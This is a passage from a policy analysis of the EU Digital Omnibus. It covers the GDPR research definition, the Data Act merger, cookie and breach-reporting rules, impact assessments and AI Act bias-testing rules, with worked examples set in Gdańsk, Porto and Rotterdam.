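The required aim is a more serious obstacle. The bank wants to earn licence fees and will keep the model secret, which adds nothing to society's general knowledge. The sentence on commercial interests does not solve this, because it allows research that "may also" serve such an interest, which implies that the research has another aim. Companies can easily claim one, and many AI developers already describe their mission as benefiting humanity. An authority would therefore have to look at what a company does, for example whether it publishes its methods and lets outsiders check the results.

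Ethical standards are also harder to identify in AI than in medicine, where an ethics committee normally reviews a study before it begins. Machine learning has conference guidelines and company policies, but no comparable compulsory review. Under Recital 28, research should also be verifiable, which is difficult if the training data and the model are both trade secrets.

The bank would therefore probably not meet the definition. A laboratory that tests a new method and publishes the results probably would, even if it belongs to a company. The answer is less clear for developers of general-purpose models that publish a technical report but withhold most of what another researcher would need to repeat the work. They contribute some knowledge, but the definition does not specify how much is enough.

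A developer that qualifies still could not treat all its work with a model as research. Running the finished product for paying customers has a different purpose, so if the model still contains personal data, the developer needs to justify that processing separately.

### The definition in the Council and Parliament

The governments removed the definition in their first compromise of February 2026, and EDRi welcomed the removal. The October mandate appears to include a definition again. On 27 November, Science Europe's *Position Statement Digital Omnibus* welcomed the progress made in the mandate and proposed further changes to the definition. Science Europe, an association of research funders and research institutions, wants the law to define research by its nature and methods, regardless of its expected contribution to innovation. It also wants the definition to cover studies that check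 earlier results. Such studies fit the Commission's text poorly, because repeating an experiment is not a novel application and may only confirm what people already know.

Science Europe's emphasis on openness and scientific independence would make it harder for a company that keeps its model secret to qualify. It would also help authorities, because it is easier to check whether a company has published its methods than to establish its motives.

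In Parliament, the joint draft report of June 2026 largely kept the Commission's definition, but its two rapporteurs have since tabled opposing versions, according to Wyber. Marina Kaljurand, a Social Democrat, would delete the sentence on commercial interests and limit research to autonomous work in the public interest. Aura Salla, of the centre-right European People's Party, follows the OECD's template for research and development, which looks for work that is novel, creative, systematic and uncertain in its outcome, with results that others can reproduce or use. A company can meet these criteria without publishing anything, because its own engineers can reproduce the results.

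Some amendments that mention AI explicitly would confirm that developing, training, testing and validating it can be scientific research if the general conditions are met. Others, from the far left and the far right, would exclude AI development altogether. Wyber, writing for Knowledge Rights 21, which represents researchers, universities and libraries, sees a tension between such an exclusion and the Commission's efforts to recruit AI researchers to Europe. The objection is fair for a university team studying how models memorise text, which would lose its research privileges because of its subject. It is weaker for commercial training, which companies could still carry out by relying on legitimate interest.

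Some members would rather have no definition. Wyber replies that courts and regulators would then continue to decide case by case what counts as research. He also expects the definition to influence other laws, including a possible EU-wide copyright exception for research. A company that counted as a research body under the GDPR could then argue for the same status under copyright law, where it would be worth far more to many AI developers.

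### Three laws folded into the Data Act

The second route concerns data that public bodies and companies hold, much of which is not about people at all. The Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, mainly gives users of connected products access to the data those products generate. A farmer can ask a tractor manufacturer for the tractor's sensor data, for instance, and have it sent to a software company. The European Commission would add the contents of three older laws:

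| Law | What it does today | What would happen to it |
|---|---|---|
| Free Flow of Non-Personal Data Regulation (2018) | Stops member states from requiring that non-personal data stay on their territory, except for public security | The ban moves to the Data Act; most of the rest disappears |
| Open Data Directive (2019) | Lets people and companies re-use accessible public-sector data, including for profit | Becomes directly applicable EU law |
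| Data Governance Act (2022) | Sets conditions for re-using protected public-sector data; regulates data intermediaries and data altruism | Joins the open-data rules in one chapter; lighter rules for intermediaries and altruism |

The merged Data Act would mostly reorganise existing law. Under recital 22, the amendments do not change the meaning of existing terms unless they clearly say so. A developer would have fewer laws to read but in most cases would gain no new right to data.

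Reactions to the merger are mixed. EARE (2026), a research alliance, supports it but fears that some changes to the conditions for re-use will reduce access to data. Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's Digital Omnibus Means for Researchers* points out that the revised GDPR and the new Data Act would define scientific research differently, even though the Omnibus is meant to simplify the rules. Berjon is more critical in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*. He finds that a few of the data provisions really simplify the rules, but that more of them would work against the Commission's own aims.

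### Public-sector data and very large companies

The new chapter keeps two regimes for public-sector data. Open data, such as weather measurements, are available for commercial re-use, including AI training. A public body normally has 20 working days to answer a request, or 40 for a complex one. The body must provide the data in a machine-readable format where possible, but it does not have to create new data or do extensive work to adapt existing data.

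Protected data include personal data, confidential business information and material covered by others' intellectual property rights. A public body may refuse to share them. If it agrees, it can require anonymisation or make the developer work in a secure processing environment, a system in which the public body controls what the developer may view, calculate and take away.

The main new rule would let public bodies impose special licence conditions and higher charges on very large companies. The Commission wants to prevent companies with large data collections from using public data to strengthen their position. Public bodies could consider a company's economic power, its ability to acquire data and whether it is a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act. A large AI developer could therefore pay more even if it is not a gatekeeper.

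The rule has two weaknesses. First, each public body could decide which companies count as very large, so a developer collecting court decisions from 27 countries might face different terms in each. In comments circulated by the Council of the EU, Czechia asked lawmakers to avoid separate national definitions. Second, it is hard to charge one company more for a file that others can download and pass on. A licence could forbid passing the file to very large companies, but that would make the data less open for everyone.

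### Data intermediaries and data altruism

A data intermediary connects people or companies that have data with those that want to use it. One could help small factories offer their machine records to AI developers. Today, intermediaries must notify an authority and keep this service legally separate from their other business. The Commission considers these rules too strict for a young market. Its proposal would make registration voluntary and require only functional separation, so an intermediary could, for instance, offer analysis through a separate unit of the same company.

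A registered intermediary could use an EU label but could not use its clients' data for its own purposes, including to train its own model. An unregistered intermediary would no longer face that ban under the Data Act, so the voluntary system would protect only clients who know to look for the label. Clients of an unregistered intermediary would have to rely on their contracts, and on the GDPR if the data concerned people.

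The proposal also excludes services whose main purpose is to trade in copyright-protected content. A marketplace that licenses novels or newspaper archives for AI training could not register, although such licensing is one of the more obvious uses for an intermediary in AI.

Data altruism means giving data for a purpose in the general interest, such as health research, without being paid more than the cost of providing it. Patients might donate their scans to a non-profit organisation that shares them with developers of diagnostic models. The Commission proposes to abolish such organisations' reporting duties and the plan for a detailed rulebook. Registered organisations would still have to be non-profit, explain the purpose beforehand and offer an electronic way to withdraw consent.

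### Trade secrets in machine data

Data from connected products can reveal how a manufacturer designs its machines. The Data Act still requires the manufacturer to share the data with the user, or with a company the user chooses, if the recipient agrees to keep trade secrets confidential. The manufacturer may refuse in exceptional cases if it shows that serious economic damage is highly likely.

The Commission would also allow a refusal when there is a high risk that the secrets will unlawfully reach companies in countries with weaker protection, or EU companies they control. Suppose a factory owner wants an AI company to train a model that predicts when a German-made robot will break down. The robot's manufacturer could refuse to send the sensor data if the AI company has a parent in a country with weaker protection and the risk is high. The manufacturer would have to explain its decision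 in writing and notify an authority, and the factory owner could challenge the refusal.

This protects manufacturers from a real danger, but it also gives them a way to keep competitors out of the repair business. Under recital 12, they need not fully analyse the other country's legal system and may consider factors as vague as "undue political influence". A small AI company could lose months disputing a refusal, even if it wins.

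*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* reports that Germany pressed the Council for stronger protection of trade secrets but then voted against the mandate. Austria wanted clearer rules on requests for data that contain trade secrets, and easier use of non-personal product data for AI. These aims can conflict, because each new reason to refuse a request leaves developers with less product data. *Österreich fordert mehr Rechtssicherheit und Innovationskraft im europäischen Datenrecht* (APA-OTS, 2026) reports that Austria rejected the compromise under discussion in early October and argued that future Commission guidelines would not provide enough legal certainty.

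### When a shared dataset contains personal data

The Data Act does not replace the GDPR. A public body needs a legal basis under the GDPR to share personal data, and a developer needs its own legal basis to train AI on that data. An open licence permits re-use of a file but provides neither legal basis. The same applies to connected products. If a company asks for data from its delivery vans, for example, the manufacturer may hand over data about the drivers only if there is a valid legal basis.

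Many datasets mix personal and non-personal data. In a list of water-meter readings, those for an industrial estate may contain nothing personal, but those for a detached house may show when someone is at home. The developer can separate the two kinds of data or apply the GDPR to the whole dataset. If the public body replaces names with codes, the developer must also consider whether the pseudonymised data are still personal data when the developer holds them.

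### Public transport records for a prediction model

Suppose a start-up in Gdańsk wants to predict how full each tram will be in half an hour. It asks the city-owned tram company for tram positions and passenger counts, and the city's transport authority for ticket-card records. These records show where and when each card was used, with a code in place of the passenger's name.

The result depends partly on who holds the data. The tram company is a public undertaking, so under the Commission's text it could decide whether to allow re-use and would not have to answer a request within 20 working days. If it allowed re-use, it could not normally give one company exclusive access. The transport authority is a public sector body, so the rules on protected data would apply to the card records, and it could refuse to share them. If the tram company held the card records instead, those rules would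 not apply, and the start-up would have to negotiate a contract.

| Data | Personal data? | What the start-up can probably obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Tram positions | Usually not, unless someone can match them to drivers' shifts | The full records, if the tram company agrees |
| Passenger counts at each stop | Usually not, but a count of one at 4.50 every morning may reveal a commuter's routine | Counts with very small numbers removed or grouped |
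| Ticket-card records | Yes for the authority if it can link cards to customers; often for the start-up too | Summary tables, or access in a secure processing environment |

The start-up should first ask whether it needs the card records. Counts and positions are probably enough to predict how full a tram will be, so the start-up would struggle to show that using people's individual journeys is necessary. A code offers limited protection, because someone who knows where a passenger lives and works may recognise her journeys and then see her visits to a clinic or a mosque.

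If the start-up also wants to predict where passengers will change lines, it has a better reason to use linked journeys. The authority could share only the total number of people who travel between each pair of stops. Or it could let the start-up train the model in a secure processing environment, then check the model for memorised journeys before releasing it.

The start-up might describe the project as scientific research. If it worked with a university and published its method, the Commission's definition would probably cover the project, and the authority would not have to assess whether the new use was compatible with selling tickets. Passengers with anonymous cards could learn about the project from notices at tram stops. Those who registered an email address should get an email, because contacting them takes little effort. If the start-up only wanted to sell an app, it would struggle,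 like the bank, to show that it aimed to add to society's knowledge.

The merger itself would change little in Gdańsk, since the tram company could withhold the same data as it can today. The merger would help the start-up more if it expanded to Lyon or Turin, where it now faces different national versions of the Open Data Directive. Some differences would remain, because member states could still be more generous than the new rules require.

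## Cookies, breach reports and impact assessments

The amendments on cookies, data breaches and impact assessments apply to the tram company in Gdańsk, which has a website and a customer list, just as they do to an AI developer. The cookie rules matter to AI because they limit what companies can collect and later train on. The breach rules matter less, except to companies that store people's conversations with chatbots. Impact assessments are part of the preparation for many AI projects.

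### Why websites ask for consent

A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser and reads again later. An online shop uses one to remember what is in the basket, and an advertising company can use one to recognise the same browser on thousands of sites. Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive requires consent before anyone stores or reads information on a person's device. It makes exceptions for transmitting a communication and for what is strictly necessary to provide an online service that the user has explicitly requested. The shop's basket falls under the second exception, but the advertising company needs consent, so the site shows a banner asking for it.

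Article 5(3) protects the device as well as the data. In 2019, the Court of Justice held in *Planet49* (C-673/17) that it applies even to information that is not personal data. If the information is personal, the GDPR governs what the company does with it afterwards. The company then needs consent under Article 5(3) to place the cookie and a legal basis under the GDPR to use the data, and in some countries different authorities supervise the two steps. The Commission argues in the memorandum to its proposal that this creates legal uncertainty and extra costs.

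The split also lets national authorities act against companies based elsewhere, because the GDPR's lead-authority system does not cover the cookie rules. In September 2025, for example, the French authority fined Google 325 million euros, partly over cookies, without having to leave the case to the Irish authority.

### The Commission's plan

Article 88a would move the consent rule into the GDPR where the user is an individual and the information involves personal data. The GDPR would then cover both steps, but cases like the French one would probably go to Ireland. Arendt's *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus* lists four purposes that would not require consent. If a site did need consent, visitors could refuse with one click, and the site could not ask again for the same purpose for at least six months.

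Article 88b was meant to replace many cookie banners. People would have set their choices once, for instance in their browser, which would have sent a machine-readable signal to every site they visited. Sites would have had to obey the signals once technical standards were available. Large browser makers would have had four years to offer the signals, according to Cornelißen. Media companies could have ignored them, because the Commission did not want to endanger the advertising income that pays for journalism.

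The memorandum mentions that AI agents could also help people make these choices, if they meet the GDPR's requirements. An agent could easily refuse on someone's behalf. Consent is harder because it must be specific and informed. A person who tells an agent to accept anything reasonable, or sets her browser to accept everything, may not know what she has agreed to.

### The Council's six exemptions

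Rijo (2026) reports in *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* that the governments removed Article 88b from their draft on 18 June 2026. PPC Land's *EU Council drops cookie signal after Google lobbying* adds that this draft still contained Article 88a. The German and French governments had their own economic objections to the Commission's plan.

In September, 19 groups asked for the signal to return in a form that would bind each company separately for each purpose. This would make consent more specific, since someone could let a newspaper count its readers but refuse to let it build an advertising profile. The October mandate nevertheless deletes both articles. It keeps the consent rule in Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive and adds exemptions, which Cornelißen sets out with their conditions:

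| Purpose | Commission: consent needed? | Council: consent needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Transmitting a communication | No | No |
| Providing a service the user explicitly requested | No | No, and this includes the service's functions |
| Measuring a site's own audience | No, if the data are aggregated and only for the site's own use | No, if the data are anonymous and aggregated, and nobody shares them, combines them with outside data or uses them for another purpose |
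| Measuring the audience of a media service | Same rule as for other sites | No, if the data are pseudonymised and there is no tracking beyond the service |
| Keeping the service or device secure | No | No |
| Measuring contextual advertising | Yes | No, if there is no profiling and no data from other sites |

Contextual advertising matches the page instead of the reader; for example, an advert for hiking boots might appear beside an article about the Alps. The exemption for it gives publishers a reason to choose advertising that does not track people across the web. The conference presentation that appears to summarise the data protection authorities' joint opinion lists such incentives among its points. iubenda's *Digital Omnibus update*, citing Euractiv, reported in May that the governments had dropped the exemption, so they must have restored it later.

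The Council kept the one-click refusal but shortened the wait before a site may ask again from six months to four. If every site asks as soon as it is allowed to, a woman who refuses tracking on 40 sites she visits every week will see 120 requests a year under the Council's text and 80 under the Commission's. If her browser signalled her refusal, only the media sites could still ask. A site has to record her refusal, usually in a cookie, so if she deletes her cookies it may ask again the next day.

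*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* reports that the four months also apply after someone consents, while Cornelißen and Rijo mention only refusals.

The Council's rules would also take effect later, because they are in a directive, which each member state must write into national law. The mandate allows 24 months for this.

### What cookie rules mean for training data

Article 5(3) has little effect on web scraping, because scraping does not read anything from a visitor's device. It matters much more for models that predict what people will click on or buy, because their developers want a record of each person's behaviour over time.

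Under the Council's exemption for audience measurement, a shop could learn without showing a cookie banner that 3,000 people looked at garden chairs in May. It could use that figure to plan its stock. It could not collect individual browsing histories under the exemption and then use them to train a recommendation model, because the data must be anonymous and serve no other purpose. To train the model on such histories, it would need consent for the cookie, and a legal basis and a compatible purpose under the GDPR for the training.

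The Commission's text would also restrict later AI training on browsing data. A company that obtained such data with consent could try to rely on legitimate interest for a new use, but under the recital this use could not involve "monitoring of large parts of the online activity" of the people concerned. An advertising network that follows people across thousands of sites would therefore struggle to train a model on their histories without asking for their consent, even under the proposed article on legitimate interest for AI.

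Companies whose customers log in depend less on cookies. A video service knows what its subscribers have watched because it streams the films to them, and the cookie that keeps them logged in falls under the exemption for requested services. Strict cookie rules can therefore give large platforms an advantage over smaller sites, which have few other ways to recognise a returning visitor.

The exemption for requested services could also cause disputes about AI assistants on phones and computers. If someone asks an assistant to summarise a document stored on her phone, reading the document is necessary for what she requested, but copying it to train the next model is not. The harder cases are features she did not ask for, such as an assistant reading all her messages to suggest replies. The Council's wording extends the exemption to a service's functions, so the provider might argue that suggesting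 replies is one of them.

### When a company must report a breach

A personal data breach can be a hacker's theft of patient files, a lost laptop or an email sent to the wrong address. Under Article 33 of the GDPR, the controller must report a breach to its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is likely to be high, Article 34 requires the controller to tell the people affected as well.

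Under the Commission's proposal, companies would have to report a breach to the authority only if it is likely to result in a high risk, and the deadline would be extended to 96 hours. Cornelißen reports that the Council's mandate has the same threshold and deadline. The duty to inform the people affected would not change, and companies would still have to record every breach.

Much would depend on what counts as a high risk. According to McDermott's *EU Proposes Major GDPR and Data Act Reforms*, the EDPB would have nine months to propose a list of high-risk situations and a common reporting form, which the Commission would then review and adopt. Companies would still have to report breaches even if the list was late.

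Kennedys warns that authorities would hear about fewer breaches, and hear about them later. Yet the authorities seem to accept the change, since the *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* presentation lists both the threshold and the deadline among the supported proposals. Their support carries some weight because they would lose the information, although they would also have fewer routine reports to process.

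### A stolen contact list

Suppose a company in Porto runs a language-learning service with an AI tutor. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, it discovers that a departing salesman has copied the names, work email addresses and phone numbers of 2,300 teachers. The file contains no passwords or payment details. The teachers may receive unwanted sales calls, and a fraudster who obtained the list could send them convincing emails.

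Under the current rule, the company has to report the theft by nine o'clock on Thursday, because there is some risk to the teachers. It probably does not have to tell them. The EDPB reached this result in its 2021 guidelines for a similar case, in which an employee copies business contacts before leaving. Under the new rule, the company would not have to report the theft. It would write down what happened and why it considered the risk low, and the authority would see this record only if it asked.

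The company would save a few hours of work, and most of the teachers would be no worse off. However, the authority could no longer notice that the same salesman had taken a list from his previous employer, or tell the company that it had underestimated the risk. The company alone would decide whether the risk was high, and it would have a reason to decide that it was not.

The result changes if the salesman also took the pupils' conversations with the tutor. Children practising a language may write about their parents' divorce or their own anxiety, so the company should expect a high risk. It would have to inform the families under both the current rule and the proposed one, but the proposal would move the deadline for its report to the authority from Thursday to Friday morning.

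The new high-risk threshold for reporting breaches would have a limited effect on chatbot providers, mainly because a leak of many users' conversations would normally be serious enough to report. The threshold matters more when a model reveals one person's telephone number to a user who has bypassed its safeguards. It is debatable whether that is a breach of security, but if it is, revealing a single number will rarely create a high risk. Authorities would then receive few reports of such leaks, even if they happened often, and would have less evidence to check a developer's claim that its model is anonymous.

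### One European portal or national ones

A bank hit by a cyberattack may currently have to report it separately to its financial supervisor, the data protection authority and a cybersecurity agency. The Commission wants ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to build a portal where a company files once and the information goes to every authority that needs it. Companies would use the portal to report incidents under five laws, including the GDPR and the rules for banks and operators of critical infrastructure. It would not cover the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents.

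White reports that the governments prefer an entry point in each country. According to The Brussels Times, the mandate adds an EU-level information point and provisions on cross-border reports. A firm that operates in one country would gain nearly as much from a national portal as from a European one, but a group with subsidiaries in nine countries might still have to learn nine systems. But a single portal would be an attractive target for attackers because it would receive reports on security weaknesses from across the EU. The Commission tried to limit this danger by generally denying ENISA access to the reports and requiring a pilot before launch.

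The national entry points may not simplify much even within one country. In comments the Council of the EU circulated in June, one government opposed defining the entry point as a single technical interface, because this could exclude existing national systems. Without a single interface, a company might find a web page with links to several forms. In the same document, Denmark repeated that it would have preferred a stronger simplification.

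### When an AI project needs an impact assessment

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a controller to write an impact assessment before high-risk processing. In it, the controller must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and set out measures to address them. If a high risk remains despite these measures, the controller must consult the data protection authority before starting the processing.

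The GDPR does not require an assessment for every use of AI. It names three cases in which one is compulsory:

- systematic and extensive evaluation of people by automated means, leading to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects
- large-scale processing of special categories of data or data on criminal convictions
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of a public area

For other cases, guidelines that the EDPB has endorsed list nine warning signs, including large-scale processing, combining datasets, innovative technology and data about vulnerable people such as children. Two signs are usually enough to require an assessment, so most developers that train a model on personal data from the web will need one, while a baker who uses a chatbot to improve the wording of an advert will not.

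The company in Porto would need an impact assessment if it wanted to train its tutor on pupils' conversations, because children are vulnerable and the technology is fairly new. It would have to explain why invented dialogues would not work as well. It would also have to consider the risk that the model might memorise a child's story and repeat it to a classmate. It could reduce this risk by removing names, leaving out conversations about family or health, and testing before release whether pupils' messages can be extracted from the model.

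### Common lists and a template

Each national authority must publish a list of the types of data processing that require an impact assessment, and the lists differ. The German authorities' common list includes using AI to manage interactions with people or evaluate them, and gives customer support as an example. A company offering the same support chatbot in several countries has to check each country's list.

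The Commission would replace these lists with one for the whole EU. A second list, optional for national authorities today, would name processing that does not require an assessment. The EDPB would prepare both, along with a common template and method, and the Commission could change them before adopting them. Kennedys expects this amendment to survive the negotiations because it leaves the duty to carry out assessments intact. The presentation on the joint opinion also includes common lists and templates among the supported proposals.

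The template would save a small developer some legal fees, but the lists could have a larger effect. If the exempt list covered ready-made office AI assistants, thousands of employers could introduce them without a written analysis of what the assistants do with staff emails. If the compulsory list named every use of generative AI, a school would need an assessment for a tool that only corrects spelling. A good list would therefore need to describe the data and the likely effect on people as well as the technology. The proposal requires a review only every three years, so an entry written for today's chatbots could be out of date long before its review.

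## How the GDPR changes fit with the amended AI Act

A school that buys software to grade essays may need an impact assessment under the GDPR and must also check its duties under the AI Act. The two laws apply together, and the EU is amending them on different timetables.

### Why a compliant AI system can still break the GDPR

The AI Act regulates AI systems as products, much as other EU laws regulate toys and lifts. It sets duties for providers, which develop a system and put it on the market, and for deployers, which use it in their work. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that providers from outside the EU must comply if they sell there. The act bans a few uses of AI, requires providers to mark AI-generated images and text, and has separate rules for general-purpose models. Its most extensive requirements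 apply to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers.

In *EU AI Act*, Fazlioglu (2026) describes the act as product safety regulation, whereas the GDPR directly protects a fundamental right. A provider can therefore build an accurate, well-documented system and still break the GDPR, for instance by training it on CVs without a legal basis.

Under Article 2(7), the AI Act does not affect the GDPR, with two exceptions. Article 59 lets developers re-use personal data for some public-interest projects in a regulatory sandbox, which is a test programme that an authority supervises. Article 4a, which the AI Omnibus added, allows developers and users of AI to process sensitive data to look for bias.

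### What the AI Omnibus changed

Parliament approved the AI Omnibus on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before many of the high-risk duties would have started. The final text, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute reproduces in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets these dates:

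| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in listed fields, such as employment, education and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| National regulatory sandboxes | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Marking of artificial content by systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
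| Ban on systems that make intimate images of identifiable people without their consent | None | 2 December 2026 |

The Commission had wanted the high-risk duties to start once it declared that technical standards and other support were ready, or by the new dates at the latest. The EDPB and the EDPS asked whether a moveable deadline would undermine legal certainty in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), issued three weeks before their opinion on the Data Omnibus. Denmark and Ireland also favoured fixed dates, according to the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026).

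Other parts of the AI Act have kept their dates. The law firm COBALT points out that the transparency obligations in Article 50, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot, still apply from 2 August 2026.

Two of the other changes affect personal data. Under the ban on intimate images, consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit, which is also the GDPR's standard for consent to the use of sensitive data. The other change concerns providers who work in a high-risk field but conclude that their own system is not high-risk. They must register it in an EU database, a duty the Commission wanted to abolish. According to the joint opinion, abolishing it would have saved at most 1,485 companies 100 euros each, while giving providers an incentive to exempt themselves without much thought. The final text keeps the registration but drops the summary of the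 provider's reasons, so an authority that doubts those reasons has to ask for the full assessment.

### Sensitive data for bias testing

To find out whether a system disadvantages a group, a tester usually has to know who belongs to that group. If the group is defined by ethnicity or religion, for example, the tester needs an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR.

Article 10(5) of the 2024 AI Act allowed providers to process special categories of personal data to detect and correct bias, but only in high-risk systems. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026 with the other high-risk rules. The AI Omnibus replaced it with Article 4a six days before that date, so Article 10(5) never took effect.

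Under Article 4a(1), a provider of a high-risk system may process sensitive data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It must also meet six conditions:

1. **No alternative.** Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
2. **Limits on re-use.** The provider restricts re-use by technical means and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
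3. **Controlled access.** Only authorised people who are bound to confidentiality can see the data, and the provider documents their access.
4. **No sharing.** The provider does not transmit the data to other parties or let them have access in another way.
5. **Deletion.** The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
6. **Written reasons.** The provider's GDPR records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

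Article 4a(2) extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The same six conditions apply, and the possible bias must also be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. A music service, for example, could hardly use this provision to check whether its recommendations work equally well for gay and straight listeners.

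The Commission's version was looser, as the joint opinion describes it:

| | Article 10(5) of 2024 | Commission's Article 4a | Final Article 4a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may rely on it | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers and deployers of any AI system or model | As in the Commission's text |
| Standard for high-risk providers | Strictly necessary | Necessary | Strictly necessary |
| Standard for everyone else | No permission | Necessary and proportionate | Strictly necessary |
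| Biases covered outside high-risk provision | None | Not clearly limited | Only those with serious effects |
| Duty on everyone else to test for bias | None | Unclear | Expressly none |

The EDPB and the EDPS supported the extension in principle but asked for a strict necessity requirement, a restriction to serious biases, and examples of systems that would justify the extension. They got most of what they asked for. Recital 9 of the official version, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the lawmakers' reasons and uses the example of software that scores applications for public permits or licences.

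Strict necessity changes less than one might expect from the debate about it, because the first condition already rules out sensitive data when other data would work. It mainly limits how much sensitive data testers can collect. For example, a tester that needs to know applicants' ethnicity cannot also collect their religion in case it becomes useful.

Recital 9 calls Article 4a a "legal basis", which could mislead developers, because a controller still needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR. Article 4a provides only the exception that Article 9 of the GDPR requires, on grounds of substantial public interest. From December 2027, providers of hiring or lending systems can probably rely on legal obligation as their basis, since the AI Act will then require them to examine their data for bias. Until then, and for companies that test for bias voluntarily, legitimate interest is the more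 likely basis.

The extension remains contentious. ztfr.eu warns that it could normalise the processing of sensitive data well beyond the original purpose, but accepts that bias also occurs outside high-risk systems and that deployers often see it more clearly than providers. In June 2026, *A view from Brussels* (Roccia, 2026) quoted Stephan Geering, privacy officer at the education software company Blackboard, as saying that "the balance isn't quite right yet."

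### Data a developer wants and data it cannot avoid

Article 4a of the AI Act has been law since July 2026, while Article 9(2)(k) of the GDPR, the exception for leftover sensitive data in AI, is still a proposal. The proposed exception covers developers who did not want the sensitive data and requires them to keep the data from having any effect, whereas Article 4a covers developers who seek out such data to use for one purpose.

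A developer could not switch freely between Article 9(2)(k) of the GDPR and Article 4a of the AI Act. If it finds applicants' religion in a set of scraped CVs, Article 9(2)(k) might let it keep that data for a while, but it would have to meet the conditions of Article 4a to use the data to test for bias. The two provisions can also work together. For example, a developer that has filtered out sensitive pages may need Article 4a to measure whether the filter has made its model worse for minorities.

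To detect bias, a tester only has to compare the system's results with people's group membership, but correcting it can create a further problem. If the developer retrains the model on records that include ethnicity, the model may memorise some of them. Article 4a requires deletion and, unlike the Commission's Article 9(5), has no exception for disproportionate effort. A careful developer would therefore correct the bias without putting the sensitive data into the model, for example by changing which facts about an applicant the model considers.

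### Testing a hiring tool for ethnic bias

A hypothetical company in Rotterdam sells software that ranks applicants for office jobs. A client notices that people with Turkish and Moroccan names rarely reach the shortlist, and the company wants to know whether its software is the cause.

The company first tests the software with pairs of invented CVs that differ only in the name. If the scores differed, the company would know that the software reacts to names, without having asked about anyone's ethnicity. In this case the scores are the same. The cause may still be something that real applicants have in common, which invented CVs would not reveal unless the company already suspected it. The company records this as its reason for using real data.

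The company surveys applicants about their ethnicity once the client has made its hiring decision, and explains what the answers are for. It could guess ethnicity from names instead, but wrong guesses would distort the result, and after the Court's judgment about the Lithuanian officials (*OT*), such guesses probably count as sensitive data too. Article 4a does not require consent, whose validity would be doubtful anyway while an applicant is hoping for a job. Answering is still voluntary, because people who feel forced may not answer truthfully.

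Among the qualified applicants who reply, 150 have a Turkish or Moroccan background and 800 do not. The software had shortlisted 60 of the first group, or 40 per cent, and 440 of the second, or 55 per cent. Chance alone would very rarely produce such a large gap. The company finds that the software favours short commutes and that the first group tends to live further from the client's offices. Without that factor, the rates are 53 and 55 per cent. The company deletes the individual answers and keeps only the percentages.

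The conditions cause three difficulties. First, a test needs enough people to give a reliable result. If only 15 Roma applicants had replied and the software had shortlisted six of them, the rate would also be 40 per cent, but the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 64 per cent. Strict necessity therefore cannot mean using as few people as possible.

Second, the company must delete the answers once it has corrected the bias, so it needs a new survey for the next version of its software. Article 4a appears to rule out a standing test group, which would be cheaper and would make versions easier to compare.

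The ban on sharing is the third difficulty. The client could run its own test as a deployer, but it could not send the answers to the company, and only the company can repair the software. It is also unclear whether an independent auditor counts as one of the "other parties", though one that works on the company's instructions, as its processor, might not. If auditors do count, the company would have to check its own product, which would make the result less credible.

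The company has been allowed to run such a test since 27 July 2026, but the AI Act will not require it to examine its data for bias until 2 December 2027. According to recital 9, the permission comes first so that providers can prepare. Anti-discrimination law already applies, so a client that knows about the bias and keeps using the software takes a legal risk.

### If the GDPR changes take effect first

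Whether the GDPR amendments will apply before the AI Act's high-risk duties depends on the negotiations. The AI Omnibus took 82 days to go from political agreement to entry into force. If the GDPR amendments move at the same speed and apply as soon as the Commission proposed, negotiators would have to agree by about 11 September 2027 for the amendments to apply before the duties for hiring and lending systems. For the amendments to apply before the duties for AI in products, they would have to agree by about 12 May 2028. Parliament expects to have a position in February 2027, so agreement by either date is possible.

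In between, several GDPR protections would be weaker before the related AI Act safeguards had arrived:

| Proposed GDPR change | High-risk safeguard not yet in force | What would still protect people |
|---|---|---|
| Machines alone may take more decisions needed for a contract | Oversight by competent staff with authority to intervene | The right to demand a human review |
| Article 88c (88bis in the Council's text) confirms legitimate interest as a basis for operating AI | Risk management throughout the system's life | The balancing test and the GDPR impact assessment |
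| Exception for leftover sensitive data | Checks of training data for errors and bias | The duty to avoid, remove or protect the data |
| More grounds to refuse access requests | Logs, and notices to people about whom the system helps decide | The GDPR's information duties and a narrower right of access |

The EDPB and the EDPS criticised the postponement before anyone knew the outcome of the GDPR amendments. They accepted that some reasons for it were objective, such as missing standards, but were "sincerely concerned" about fundamental rights while AI was changing so fast. They suggested keeping the original date for some duties, such as those on transparency. The GDPR amendments make their concern more serious, above all for automated decisions. A bank could let a model reject loan applicants on its own before the AI Act required the bank to assign a competent person to oversee the model.

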